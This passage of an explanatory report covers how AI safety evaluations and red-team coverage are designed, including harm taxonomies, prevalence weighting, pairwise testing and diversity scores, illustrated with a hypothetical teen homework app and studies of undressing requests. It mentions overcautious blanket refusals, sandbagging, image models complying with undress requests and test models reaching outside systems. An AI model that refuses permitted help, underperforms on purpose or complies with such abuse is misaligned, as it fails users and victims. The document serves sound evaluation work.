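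They suggest that testers borrow the safety factor from engineering, where a designer builds a structure to hold several times the expected load. A tester would treat the failure rate on a benchmark as a lower bound and add a margin for what the test left out. This is a sensible precaution against new kinds of attack, but it doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Most everyday requests are harmless, so a benchmark made entirely of hostile prompts will usually produce a far higher failure rate than a platform's daily traffic. That rate can still be too low for the one kind of abuse that the benchmark omitted.

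A binary score can also reward a model for being useless. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues studied, 24 measure only safety, not whether the agent can still do legitimate work. An agent that refused every task would be impossible to sell but would still pass every refusal test.

### Once the test is public

A published benchmark tends to become easier because developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the test prompts and discussions of them. Yu and colleagues list this contamination as a risk that benchmark designers should check for. A model might learn to refuse the published wording but still answer the same request phrased differently. Most benchmarks are exposed to this problem, since 89% of those in the review use a fixed dataset.

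Scores can also rise because models are becoming generally more capable. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that results on many safety benchmarks, including fixed tests of resistance to attack, closely track general ability. The gains may still be real, since a more capable model may be better at recognizing harmful requests. But that ability could also make its answers more useful to an attacker when it does comply.

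Platforms change as well. Even a perfect test of Grok in November 2025 would have been out of date by Christmas, because X had added an "Edit Image" button.

Keeping the prompts secret helps with contamination, because a model can't have memorized a test its developer has never seen. But this protection weakens with use, since testing a commercial model over the internet sends every prompt to the developer's servers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts resemble what people do on any particular platform.

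Another solution is to keep replacing the prompts. Yu and colleagues describe one benchmark that draws on current news and forums and another that repeats its human evaluations every two months. New prompts keep a test closer to current use but make the scores harder to compare over time, since a worse result might come from a worse model or harder prompts. A tester can get some of both benefits by keeping part of the set fixed and renewing the rest.

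### Anthropic's recommendations

Developers have known about many of these problems for years. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many existing test suites as limited indicators of models' capabilities or safety. On November 13, 2026, the company gave further advice on the subject, based on its own experience.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its skills. This includes harm the user doesn't intend, such as when someone asks about the right dose of a drug and gets a dangerous answer. A test limited to openly malicious requests would miss these cases.

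The first step is to define the behavior before building the test. According to Business Standard, the company also wants developers to separate tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change affected that behavior. X, for example, could have run the same requests with and without each of its January restrictions to learn more about how much each contributed to the fall in sexualized images.

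Anthropic also recommends involving subject experts, such as psychologists or biologists, alongside measurement specialists. The subject experts can suggest realistic situations and decide what a good answer would be, which is often not a refusal. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It could score well on a test that counts refusals, but someone in a crisis would get no support or direction to human help. Anthropic therefore advises developers to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

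It recommends testing conversations with a second model that plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says. Business Standard gives the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question might pass on its own, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

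Under this approach, a model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate response. This is much stricter than counting individual attacks. If one of five attacks in a conversation succeeded, Conley and Chang's method would give a rate of 20%, while the stricter rule would give a complete failure. The result also depends heavily on conversation length. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each reply would fail about 18% of ten-reply conversations and 64% of fifty-reply conversations. Testers who use the rule need to report how long their conversations were so that others can interpret the scores.

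The advice also includes using new and varied test data to reduce contamination, and recording the test configuration so that others can repeat the test. Ryan lists three steps the company would take first: define what to measure, check automatic graders against human judgment, and report statistical uncertainty. These steps are useful for almost any test, but none by itself makes a test resemble a platform.

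Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. Developers sometimes switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure its underlying behavior, and the model may then reach systems outside the test. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. When a platform's risks come from live websites and real accounts, such precautions also remove some of what testers need to observe.

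For Anthropic, a safety evaluation comes down to whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. On a platform, the answer can depend on how much of the situation testers include in that input. A one-line request to change someone's clothes in a photograph could come from a fashion designer or a harasser. The request is easier to judge if testers also include the thread and specify that the photograph belongs to another user and that the reply will appear publicly beneath it. Only people who know the product can supply those details, and they would have to do it again each time the product changed.

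## How are the harms of one platform defined and weighted?

To test for the harms of its platform, a company needs a list of them and some idea of how much each matters. It can start from a published general harm taxonomy, but these taxonomies disagree about which harms to include and aren't written for a particular product. The company then has to adapt the list to its own features, users and rules, and estimate how often people will attempt each kind of abuse.

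### Three general taxonomies

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, wrote its hazard taxonomy for testing general-purpose chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the taxonomy's 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as nerve gas. Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice (on health, law, money or elections), are "contextual", meaning that whether they do harm can depend on the platform. A company can leave a contextual hazard out of its tests if it doesn't apply, as an erotic fiction app might do with sexual content.

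*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) has a much longer list of 314 specific risks, drawn from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. It sorts the risks into 45 groups, then combines those into 16 broader groups, and finally into four. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns the list into a benchmark.

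In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *NIST AI 600-1*, a voluntary guide with 12 broad categories of risk. Several have no counterpart in AILuminate, including confabulation (confident false statements), environmental impacts and "human-AI configuration", which covers problems such as relying too heavily on a system. Unlike AILuminate, NIST has no separate category for suicide and self-harm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counts more than 400 suggested actions in the guide (*Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024). NIST says these mainly address governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure.

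All three would have given a tester some reason to consider the abuse that later happened on X, though none would have been enough. NIST's category of obscene, degrading or abusive content covers fake intimate images of real people. AILuminate's sex-related crimes include sharing intimate content without consent, but the first version of the benchmark used only text prompts and text responses, so it couldn't have shown a model altering a photograph. MLCommons has since added French and Chinese versions, as well as English-only tests that combine text with images.

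One of the 45 groups in AIR 2024 is non-consensual nudity. Of the 13 companies whose policies the researchers compared, only Stability AI, which makes image generators, mentioned it. The researchers suggest that companies with only language models had less reason to do so. This is plausible, but it shows the weakness of building a taxonomy from policies. A harm is listed only after somebody has written a rule about it, and a company that adds image editing to a chatbot may still have the rules it wrote for text.

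The number of risks in a category is also a poor guide to its importance. In AIR 2024, 72 of the 314 risks combine a privacy violation with a type of data, and another 60 combine a form of discrimination with a personal characteristic. A tester who wrote the same number of prompts for every risk would devote 42% of them to these two subjects. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard in each of its two main test sets, so defamation gets as many prompts as child sexual exploitation. Equal numbers make the results for each hazard about equally precise, but an average over all hazards is a poor measure of the harm on any real platform.

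### Deriving a list for a homework helper

Suppose a company is about to launch a homework helper for students aged 13 to 17. Students can type a question or photograph a worksheet. They can also make and edit pictures for class presentations, and share anything they produce with their class in the app.

The company can begin by working out what someone could do with each feature, alone or combined with others. A student could upload a classmate's yearbook photo, edit it into something sexual or humiliating, and send it to everyone the classmate knows. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that contribute to fake intimate images, including the model, the interface that makes it easy to use and the channel that distributes the result. Grok's public account on X combined all three. The homework helper would also combine them,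 but on a smaller scale, with classmates as the audience.

The users are minors, so sexual content stays on the list. Specialized advice needs a stricter rule than AILuminate's, under which even an inaccurate answer about medicine passes if it includes a disclaimer. That rule might be enough for adults comparing insurance policies, but a 14-year-old who wants to stay awake all night before an exam may not read the disclaimer. Exam stress, dieting and loneliness also matter more on this platform than topics such as election advice.

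The product can hurt people who never use it. In the cases that Ding and colleagues describe, the person in the picture usually has no part in making it. The homework helper could hurt classmates without an account, teachers, parents and students at other schools. A survey of users would miss their complaints, so the company needs a way for anyone to report a picture, and should ask teachers and parents what worries them before launch.

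Languages usually multiply the entries already on the list. The company may offer the app in English and Spanish, but students will type in whatever language they speak at home, and in slang that changes every few months. The first version of AILuminate applied the same rules in every region and came only in American English, so the company could not use it to test whether the helper recognizes a Spanish euphemism for self-harm.

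The company also has to write down its rules, including what students may do. A history student needs to read about genocide, and a biology student needs to see pictures of the human body. AILuminate makes exceptions for educational discussion of hateful views and for stories in which a character encourages a crime. A homework helper needs more of these exceptions than most products, and it also needs a test for needless refusals.

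The company can check all of this against past incidents. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred primary sources, and included investigative journalism because journalists have often discovered such harms. The company can read about Grok, search incident databases and ask schools about cases that never reached the press. It should look for incidents involving products with similar features, even if the products were otherwise quite different. For example, a social network's incidents are relevant to a homework app if both let people edit someone else's photograph and post the result.

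Part of the resulting list might look like this:

| Harm on the homework helper | How the company found it | Closest AILuminate hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A student undresses a classmate in an edited photo and shares it with the class | Features, past incidents | Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation |
| A student who asks about nutrition gets a plan for extreme dieting | Users | Suicide and self-harm, which includes disordered eating |
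| A student has the helper write a believable false story about a named teacher | People who are not users | Defamation |
| The helper misses a cry for help in slang or in Spanish | Languages | Suicide and self-harm, but not in Spanish |
| The helper refuses to explain contraception for a biology assignment | Rules | None |
| A student photographs an exam during the exam and gets the answers | Features, rules | None |

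These entries are much narrower than categories such as "sexual content" or "self-harm". Each describes a person, an action and usually a feature, so a tester can write inputs for it and a grader can tell whether the harm occurred. The list will still have gaps, because each step depends on somebody having thought of the harm or seen it.

### One image, several verdicts

The rules matter because one platform's rules can allow an output that another's block. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *PolicyShiftGuard* whether automatic image filters can follow a platform's own rules. They wrote 28 policies, each for one kind of risk in one kind of setting, such as nudity in medical education or nudity on a strict family service. The medical policy can allow exposed nudity in an educational picture, while the family policy blocks it everywhere.

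To label the images, the researchers had three AI models record facts about each one, such as whether it showed exposed body parts or had a medical context. A fixed rule for each policy then turned those facts into a decision to allow or block. Of the 265 images, 262 were allowed under some combinations of policies and blocked under others. The researchers chose images near the boundaries between policies, so this 99% rate doesn't apply to online pictures in general.

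Most filters did badly. Song and colleagues gave each model an accuracy score and a policy shift score, which rewards a model only if it correctly changes its verdict on the same image when the policy changes. Meta's filter model, Llama Guard 4, had an average accuracy of 51.4%, about chance, and a policy shift score of 1.6 out of 100. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2% and 50.6. The researchers' own larger model, trained for this task, reached 78.1% and 72.1, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% on the family of policies used in training to 69.9% on new ones. Human reviewers agreed with the labels about 89% of the time, so part of each model's apparent error may come from debatable labels.

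The company behind the homework helper has to write its own rule and test the filter against it, because neither the medical policy nor the family policy fits. Students need anatomical diagrams, but the company would not want them to make nude pictures of a recognizable person and present them as biology. A good score under the filter maker's default policy is weak evidence that the filter will enforce the company's rule, especially if the filter tends to ignore the policy it is given.

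### What people asked of image editors on Hugging Face

A list of harms doesn't show how often people will attempt them. AI Forensics, the nonprofit that analyzed Grok's images, gathered some evidence on this from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The site also hosts "Spaces", small apps that let anyone try a model in a web browser.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests. In the first, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence that the Space's creator had added a filter on the output, and none filtered the input. A missing filter matters less if the underlying model can't produce nudity or refuses to, so the researchers also tested nine models that powered the most prominent image-editing Spaces.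 They asked each model, in the same words and without trying to trick it, to undress a person in a photograph. The photograph was AI-generated, so there was no real victim. Seven of the nine models complied.

This result comes from nine models and one request, so it shows little more than that the ability is easy to find on the site. Even if the nine had been a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The researchers instead started from Hugging Face's relevance ranking, which is a sensible way to learn what a typical visitor will come across, but the result can't be extended to the 2.9 million models on the site.

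Secondhand accounts are less precise about such details. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, refers to seven of nine "tools" and to images of women and children, but the original test covered nine models and used one artificial picture. A company that uses incident databases to build its list should trace each entry to its source.

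The third test measured demand. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded what users asked for and always returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they collected 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. A model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. About 790 requests (73%) were classified as sexual. In 83% of those, the user wanted to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or about 53 requests, targeted a minor. Recognizable people, such as celebrities, appeared in only 3.6% of requests.

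If the submissions were independent, the margin of error on the 73% would be less than three percentage points. But the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy, so nobody knows how many people sent the requests. The error message may also have encouraged users to reword their requests, and each attempt would count as another submission. If everyone with a sexual request tried three wordings and everyone else tried once, only about 47% of the users would have made sexual requests.

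Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because, unlike some others on the site, their Spaces weren't advertised as sexual. That is reasonable for a comparison with Spaces that are, but the figure could easily be too high for ordinary image editors. People who want to remove a background can use plenty of well-known apps, so an unfamiliar Space may attract more of the people whose requests those apps refuse. It is also unclear how many of the people in the uploaded photos were real.

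Even with these doubts, the study should worry anyone who plans to launch an image editor without filters. If the true share were a tenth of the measured one, about one request in 14 would still be sexual. The researchers shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication. AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), reports that the group has since built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. A host could use a similar tool to find risky apps, although it would measure what the apps can do, not what people ask of them.

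### Weighting by prevalence

Once a company has an estimate of prevalence, it can combine it with its test results. In their review of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The term in brackets is the share of test requests that the model doesn't refuse. Multiplying it by prevalence gives a rough estimate of the share of all requests that will belong to the category and get an answer. This corresponds to q times p in the formula for expected harm, leaving out traffic volume and severity.

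Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They combine its refusal rates in tests built on AIR 2024 with prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model is far out of date, so the numbers are useful only for showing how the method works. For two of the four categories, the printed results also don't follow from the formula:

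| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Result of the formula, per 100,000 requests | Result in the paper, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 | 120 |

For violence, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³. For sexual content, it gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 9.0 × 10⁻³. Two rows were probably mixed up, because exchanging the two prevalences produces the paper's figures exactly. The table alone doesn't show whether the prevalences or the results are wrong, and the conclusion depends on which. According to the printed results, answered requests for violent content are almost ten times as common as those for sexual content, but with the printed prevalences, those for sexual content are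 about six times as common.

The refusal rates for these two categories are only about four percentage points apart, so a company that looked at refusals alone would treat them as similar problems. The categories differ mainly in prevalence, which can also vary widely between platforms. If the 73% from the Hugging Face decoys replaced the 5.93% from WildChat, the result for sexual content would rise from 901 to about 11,100 per 100,000 requests. This calculation is hypothetical, because Claude 3 Haiku doesn't edit photographs and nobody knows how often it would have refused the requests that the decoys received.

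That mismatch is a general problem with the method. The refusal rate comes from one set of requests and the prevalence from another, and the formula assumes that the model refuses both at the same rate. Benchmark prompts in a category are usually written to be refused. Real conversations with the same label may include a request for a novel's love scene, which the model may rightly answer, and the formula then overestimates harmful answers. It can also underestimate them if real users are more persistent or inventive than the benchmark's writers.

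The formula also leaves out severity. In the recomputed table, answered requests about sexual content are about 820 times as common as those about self-harm. A company that divided 1,000 tests among the four categories in proportion to prevalence would run only seven on self-harm. To justify giving the two categories equal attention, it would have to judge one harmful answer about self-harm to be about 820 times as bad as one sexual answer. That judgment may be reasonable for the homework helper, where a bad answer might reach a suicidal 14-year-old. But someone should make it openly, preferably with advice from psychologists, teachers and the people at risk.

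Before launch, the homework company has no prevalence figures of its own, so it has to work with ranges. Suppose its tests show that the picture tool refuses 95% of attempts to sexualize a classmate, and the company guesses that these attempts will make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of all requests. The formula gives between 0.5 and 50 answered requests per 100,000. If requests for extreme diets make up 1 in 1,000 and the helper refuses 90% of them, the figure is 10. Either problem could be the more frequent one, depending on the guess. Another thousand tests of the refusal rate wouldn't show which one is, but a small, closely watched trial with a few schools might.

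### Tests drawn from real traffic

A company with an existing product can use its own traffic both to measure prevalence and to build tests. OpenAI has built tests this way with Challenging Prompts and with the conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed. Zhang and colleagues described self-assessments at Anthropic that also find misuse, which people can then study and test for.

Tests built from a product's user logs avoid much of the guesswork of inventing prompts. They contain the spelling mistakes, odd requests and mixtures of languages that real users produce. A random sample also roughly reflects how common each kind of input is, at least among the people using the product at the time. WildChat is a public alternative for outsiders, but its frequencies reflect the people who used that service and may not fit a homework app or an image editor.

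Privacy limits what these tests can contain. Williams and colleagues rightly used de-identified conversations, but removing personal details can also remove the evidence of harm. A request for an embarrassing story about a named classmate may look like ordinary fiction once the name is gone. The problem is worse for photographs, because blurring the face removes what makes the picture abusive. Bouchaud and Semenzin similarly chose not to record who sent each request, so they could not count users. The homework company would be storing children's conversations, so it may have to delete most of them quickly and rely on summary counts.

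Abuse that filters miss leaves a different gap in a test set made from flagged conversations. For example, students might send the homework helper 100 openly violent requests and 1,000 subtle requests for material to bully a classmate. A filter that catches 90% of the violent requests and 1% of the bullying requests would flag 90 violent requests and 10 bullying requests. The test set would then make violence look nine times as common as bullying, when it is actually a tenth as common. Improving the model until it passed this test could leave the bullying unaddressed.

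Random sampling avoids the filter's bias, but it finds rare abuse slowly, and a grader still has to recognize the abuse in each conversation. Anthropic's self-assessment doesn't depend on sampling, but a model that answered a request because it failed to detect the harm may miss it again when assessing the conversation. Some of these cases can be caught through complaints from users and from people outside the platform, who often know about a fake picture before the company does.

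Records of past traffic don't cover features that don't exist yet. A sample of requests to Grok from before X added its "Edit Image" button could not show how people would use the button. If the homework company launched its text chat a year before its picture tool, that year's chat logs would contain almost no requests to undress classmates, because students would have had no tool to do it with. Even an accurate replay of those conversations with Williams and colleagues' method would not reveal the problem.

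Traffic also depends on how the product responds. Users who receive a few refusals may stop asking, so low prevalence can result from good safeguards. If the company then removed the safeguards because harmful requests seemed rare, the requests could return. On X, requests multiplied after people saw what Grok would do. For a new feature, the company therefore has to borrow prevalence figures from similar products, try the feature with a small group, or run its own decoy. A decoy would be hard to justify in an app for children, because they would be typing requests into a fake tool.

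## How is red-team coverage mapped against a harm taxonomy?

Testers can map their coverage against a harm taxonomy by keeping a table of how many tests they have run for each combination of harm, tactic, feature, language and user. Without this coverage map, a team could run 500 tests for sexual content, see no failures, and not notice that all 500 were typed requests in English. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way to fill such a table, by generating tests from a detailed risk taxonomy combined with a range of attack methods.

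### A map for the homework helper

Suppose the company behind the homework helper has settled on 12 harms. It then lists ten families of tactic, such as role-play, false claims of authority and splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. One of the ten should be "no tactic", because a plain request was often enough on X. The helper has five features: typed questions, photographed worksheets, making pictures, editing pictures and sharing with the class. The company also chooses eight languages and two lengths, a single message or a longer conversation. Each combination of one value from every axis is a cell:

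12 × 10 × 5 × 8 × 2 = 9,600 cells

With 30 tests in each cell, the company would have to run 288,000 tests. A person who took one minute to grade each result would need 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Even then, 30 harmless results in a cell would rule out only a fairly high failure rate for that cell.

Some of these cells are impossible. For example, a student can't use a text-only feature to make a fake nude image of a classmate. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing applications built on language models, uses rules to remove incompatible combinations. In its tests of a car's navigation assistant, a request for a repair shop can't also specify a type of food.

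The homework company should mark its impossible cells instead of deleting them, because a product update can make them possible. A sixth feature would also add 1,920 empty cells.

### Testing every pair

Software engineers had too many combinations to test long before language models existed. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs that each have ten possible values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different inputs appear together in at least one test. Each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 pairs, which is why one tool could cover every pair with 180 tests.

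On the homework map, each test combines five values and so covers ten pairs, such as "editing pictures" with "Spanish". The 12 harms and 10 tactics form 120 pairs, and each test can include only one of these, so the company needs at least 120 tests. If arranged carefully, 120 tests can also cover all the pairs that involve the other axes. They would cover only 1.25% of the map's cells.

Covering larger combinations costs more:

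| What must appear in at least one test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every single value | 12 |
| Every pair of values | 120 |
| Every combination of three values | 960 |
| Every combination of four values | 4,800 |
| Every combination of all five values | 9,600 |

Pairwise testing works well when most failures depend on only one or two conditions. For example, a microwave oven might fail only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes. A set of tests that covers every pair of settings must include that combination.

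Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence that many software failures are this simple. They cite a review of 342 medical device recalls, 109 of which had records detailed enough to show what triggered the failure. Pairwise testing could have detected 97% of those flaws. In bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Pairwise testing was less effective on planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

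NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore warns that testing pairs is not enough, and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. This saves a lot of work on a system with many inputs that each have a few values, but much less on the homework map, which has few axes with many values. Testing every combination of four values there would take at least 4,800 tests, half as many as testing every cell once.

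### Pairs and language models

There are good reasons to doubt that the evidence from software transfers to language models. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to programs whose inputs have a small set of distinct values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, but a conversation is itself a sequence of events. "Role-play" also covers many possible prompts, unlike a single setting such as high power, and Angell and colleagues found that wording alone can make a large difference.

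A single test can also miss a failure because model outputs vary randomly. A software bug usually appears whenever the right conditions occur together, but a model that fails one time in 50 under some combination of conditions would pass a single test of that combination 98% of the time.

According to *TestifAI* (2026), earlier researchers used combinatorial methods on neural networks mainly to produce varied tests, not to model how conditions interact. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) came closer to checking whether pairwise testing works. They gave four fairly small open models 1,500 questions about photographs. They changed the photographs in five ways, such as blurring them, and the wording of the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so there were 400 ways to combine a changed photograph with a changed question. They ran all 400 for every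 question, so they could calculate what any smaller selection would have missed.

For the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 26–29% of the questions that survived every separate change failed under at least one combination. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
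|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise testing did better than random choice but worse than simply trying the strongest changes first. The pairs came from four axes, the kind and strength of each change. The pairwise tests would have found every vulnerable question if each one failed whenever two particular values occurred together. They found little more than half, so the rest must have needed a more specific combination. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on pairs, although the failures were wrong answers, not harmful ones.

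Sorokin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-Chat, for harmful output. Four-way combinations, random choice and an existing coverage matrix mostly found similar numbers of failures. A guided search, which built new tests from the most successful earlier ones, had on average 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative. Some of that advantage could be grader error, because the same model scored tests during the search and judged the final results, so the search could also have found inputs that the model scored too high.

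Random choice may have done as well as four-way testing because each run had about 1,000 tests. On the homework map, 120 random tests would miss about 37% of the harm-tactic pairs, while 1,000 would miss about 0.02%. Arranging tests carefully matters most when they are expensive and the budget is small.

Nobody appears to have published a test of pairwise coverage itself on harmful output. The homework company could still use it for a cheap first pass, perhaps by having people run 120 realistic conversations. It would need to repeat each test several times because the model's responses vary randomly and, after a failure, change one value at a time to learn which of the five mattered.

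### Breadth, depth and diversity

The breadth of a test set is the share of possible cells with at least one test, and its depth is the number of tests in each cell. An average depth can hide poor breadth. The homework company could put 240 tests in each of 1,200 cells, leave the other 8,400 empty, and still average 30 tests per cell. It should also report the minimum and the median.

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) uses a coverage matrix with 420 cells, one for each combination of 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. A language model writes the same number of prompts for each cell. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) reports how outside researchers used this method on the model before its release.

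Even a cell with many tests can have an important gap. Ugarte and colleagues point to a safety dataset with 839 entries about drugs, only one of which mentioned fentanyl, which they describe as the leading cause of drug-related deaths. Most of the others concerned more traditional drugs, such as cocaine. A map with one cell for drugs would show 839 tests without revealing this gap.

To find gaps inside a cell, testers need to measure diversity, meaning how much its tests differ from one another. A common measure is 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU scores how much the prompts' wording overlaps. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a version that compares single words. This version is easy to compute, but it would treat "make him look drunk" and "give my teacher a hangover" as quite different because they share no words.

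Other measures use an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of these is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023. It estimates how many distinct items a set contains. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives the calculation for text:

1. Compute the similarity between every two of the m prompts in the set, where 1 means the same meaning and 0 means unrelated, and enter the results in a table with m rows and m columns.
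2. Find the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of meaning, and scale them to add up to 1. Call them λ₁ to λₘ.
3. Calculate the score:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Cells with the same depth can have different scores. If a cell contains 30 copies of one prompt, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If it contains ten copies each of three unrelated prompts, three eigenvalues are 1/3 and the score is 3. If it contains 28 copies of one of those prompts and one copy of each of the other two, the score is about 1.3.

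*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score to the average distance between items because an average can hide how the items group together. Suppose one set of four prompts consists of two unrelated pairs of duplicates, and another has four different prompts, each with a similarity of 1/3 to every other. The average pairwise similarity is 1/3 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 3.5 for the second.

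The score depends on the embedding model, so testers can compare two sets only if they used the same model for both. A high score isn't always good, because off-topic prompts would raise it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also warns that varied embeddings don't guarantee varied attack styles or kinds of risk. Extra prompts may still be useful when the score is low, since two wordings with nearly the same embedding can have very different elicitation probabilities.

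### Scores that count categories

Some researchers reduce coverage to one number. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use six threat categories, including data exfiltration (leaking private information) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Their coverage score is the share of those categories in which at least one prompt triggered a failure:

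coverage = categories with at least one failure / all categories

They compared five methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and gave each the same number of queries:

| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Found in its weakest category | Categories triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Ready-made attack templates | 18 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
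| AdvPrompter, an automated attack tool | 23 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| The researchers' own method | 47 | 5 | 6 of 6 |

Methods that found 18, 23 and 47 vulnerabilities all get a perfect score because each found at least one in all six categories. The templates had only one finding in the last category, and a second would not have raised their score.

A category also counts toward coverage only if the model fails in it. A tester who ran 1,000 varied tests for sandbagging and found no failures would get the same credit as one who never tested for it. A developer that fixed every failure in one category would see its coverage score fall, even if it kept running the same tests. Separate columns for tests run and failures found would avoid this problem.

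Unlike a total, the score does show when a method finds vulnerabilities in only a few categories. When Wei, Chen and colleagues stopped requiring their method to spread its search over the categories, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming tool for agents, measures how evenly findings are spread. One of its measures, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two findings drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories:

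Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of findings in category k. If 97 of 100 findings involve stolen passwords and the other three fall one each into three other categories, all four categories count as triggered, but the index is only 0.06, compared with 0.75 for an even split. *ASPIRE* pairs the index with Shannon entropy, which the Vendi score also uses, because rare categories barely affect the index. Neither measure reflects how many tests it took to get the findings.

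In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage using the model's internal activity. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model and extract the main directions in which this activity varies. They treat these directions as safety concepts and measure how many of them a new test set activates, alone and in combination. They designed the score so that near-duplicates and harmless prompts don't raise it, and their experiments suggest that this works.

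This could help a company spot 30 prompts that are all the same test. However, outsiders can't compute the score for a commercial model without access to its internal activity. The directions also come from a chosen set of harmful prompts, so the score may miss harms outside that set.

### Coverage by language and region

Some studies publish enough detail to reconstruct part of a coverage map. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) lists 726 prompts by kind of misconduct: 334 concern illegal activities, 256 unethical activities and 136 disinformation. It also lists them by tactic, from 254 that used role-play to 66 that added noise or distractions. But readers need counts for each combination of misconduct and tactic to find the ones that weren't tested. From the separate totals, the number of disinformation prompts that added noise or distractions could be anything from 0 to 66.

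*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) varies only the language of the test. The researchers used 726 prompts, half of them with images, in both US English and Mexican Spanish. They used human translators because machine translation can distort idioms and might filter hostile text differently depending on the kind of harm. Because the content was the same in both languages, a difference in results is good evidence that the language matters. But the translators didn't adapt the prompts to Mexican culture, so the tests can't show what people in Mexico would ask for.

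For that, a map needs places as well as languages. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), which tests whether models will write disinformation, pairs each language with a location, and one of its comparison methods draws claims evenly across these pairs. A homework helper in Spanish might face different slang, rumors and school rules in Mexico than in Spain. If the company split its eight languages into 20 such pairs, its map would grow from 9,600 cells to 24,000.

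### Deciding where to test more

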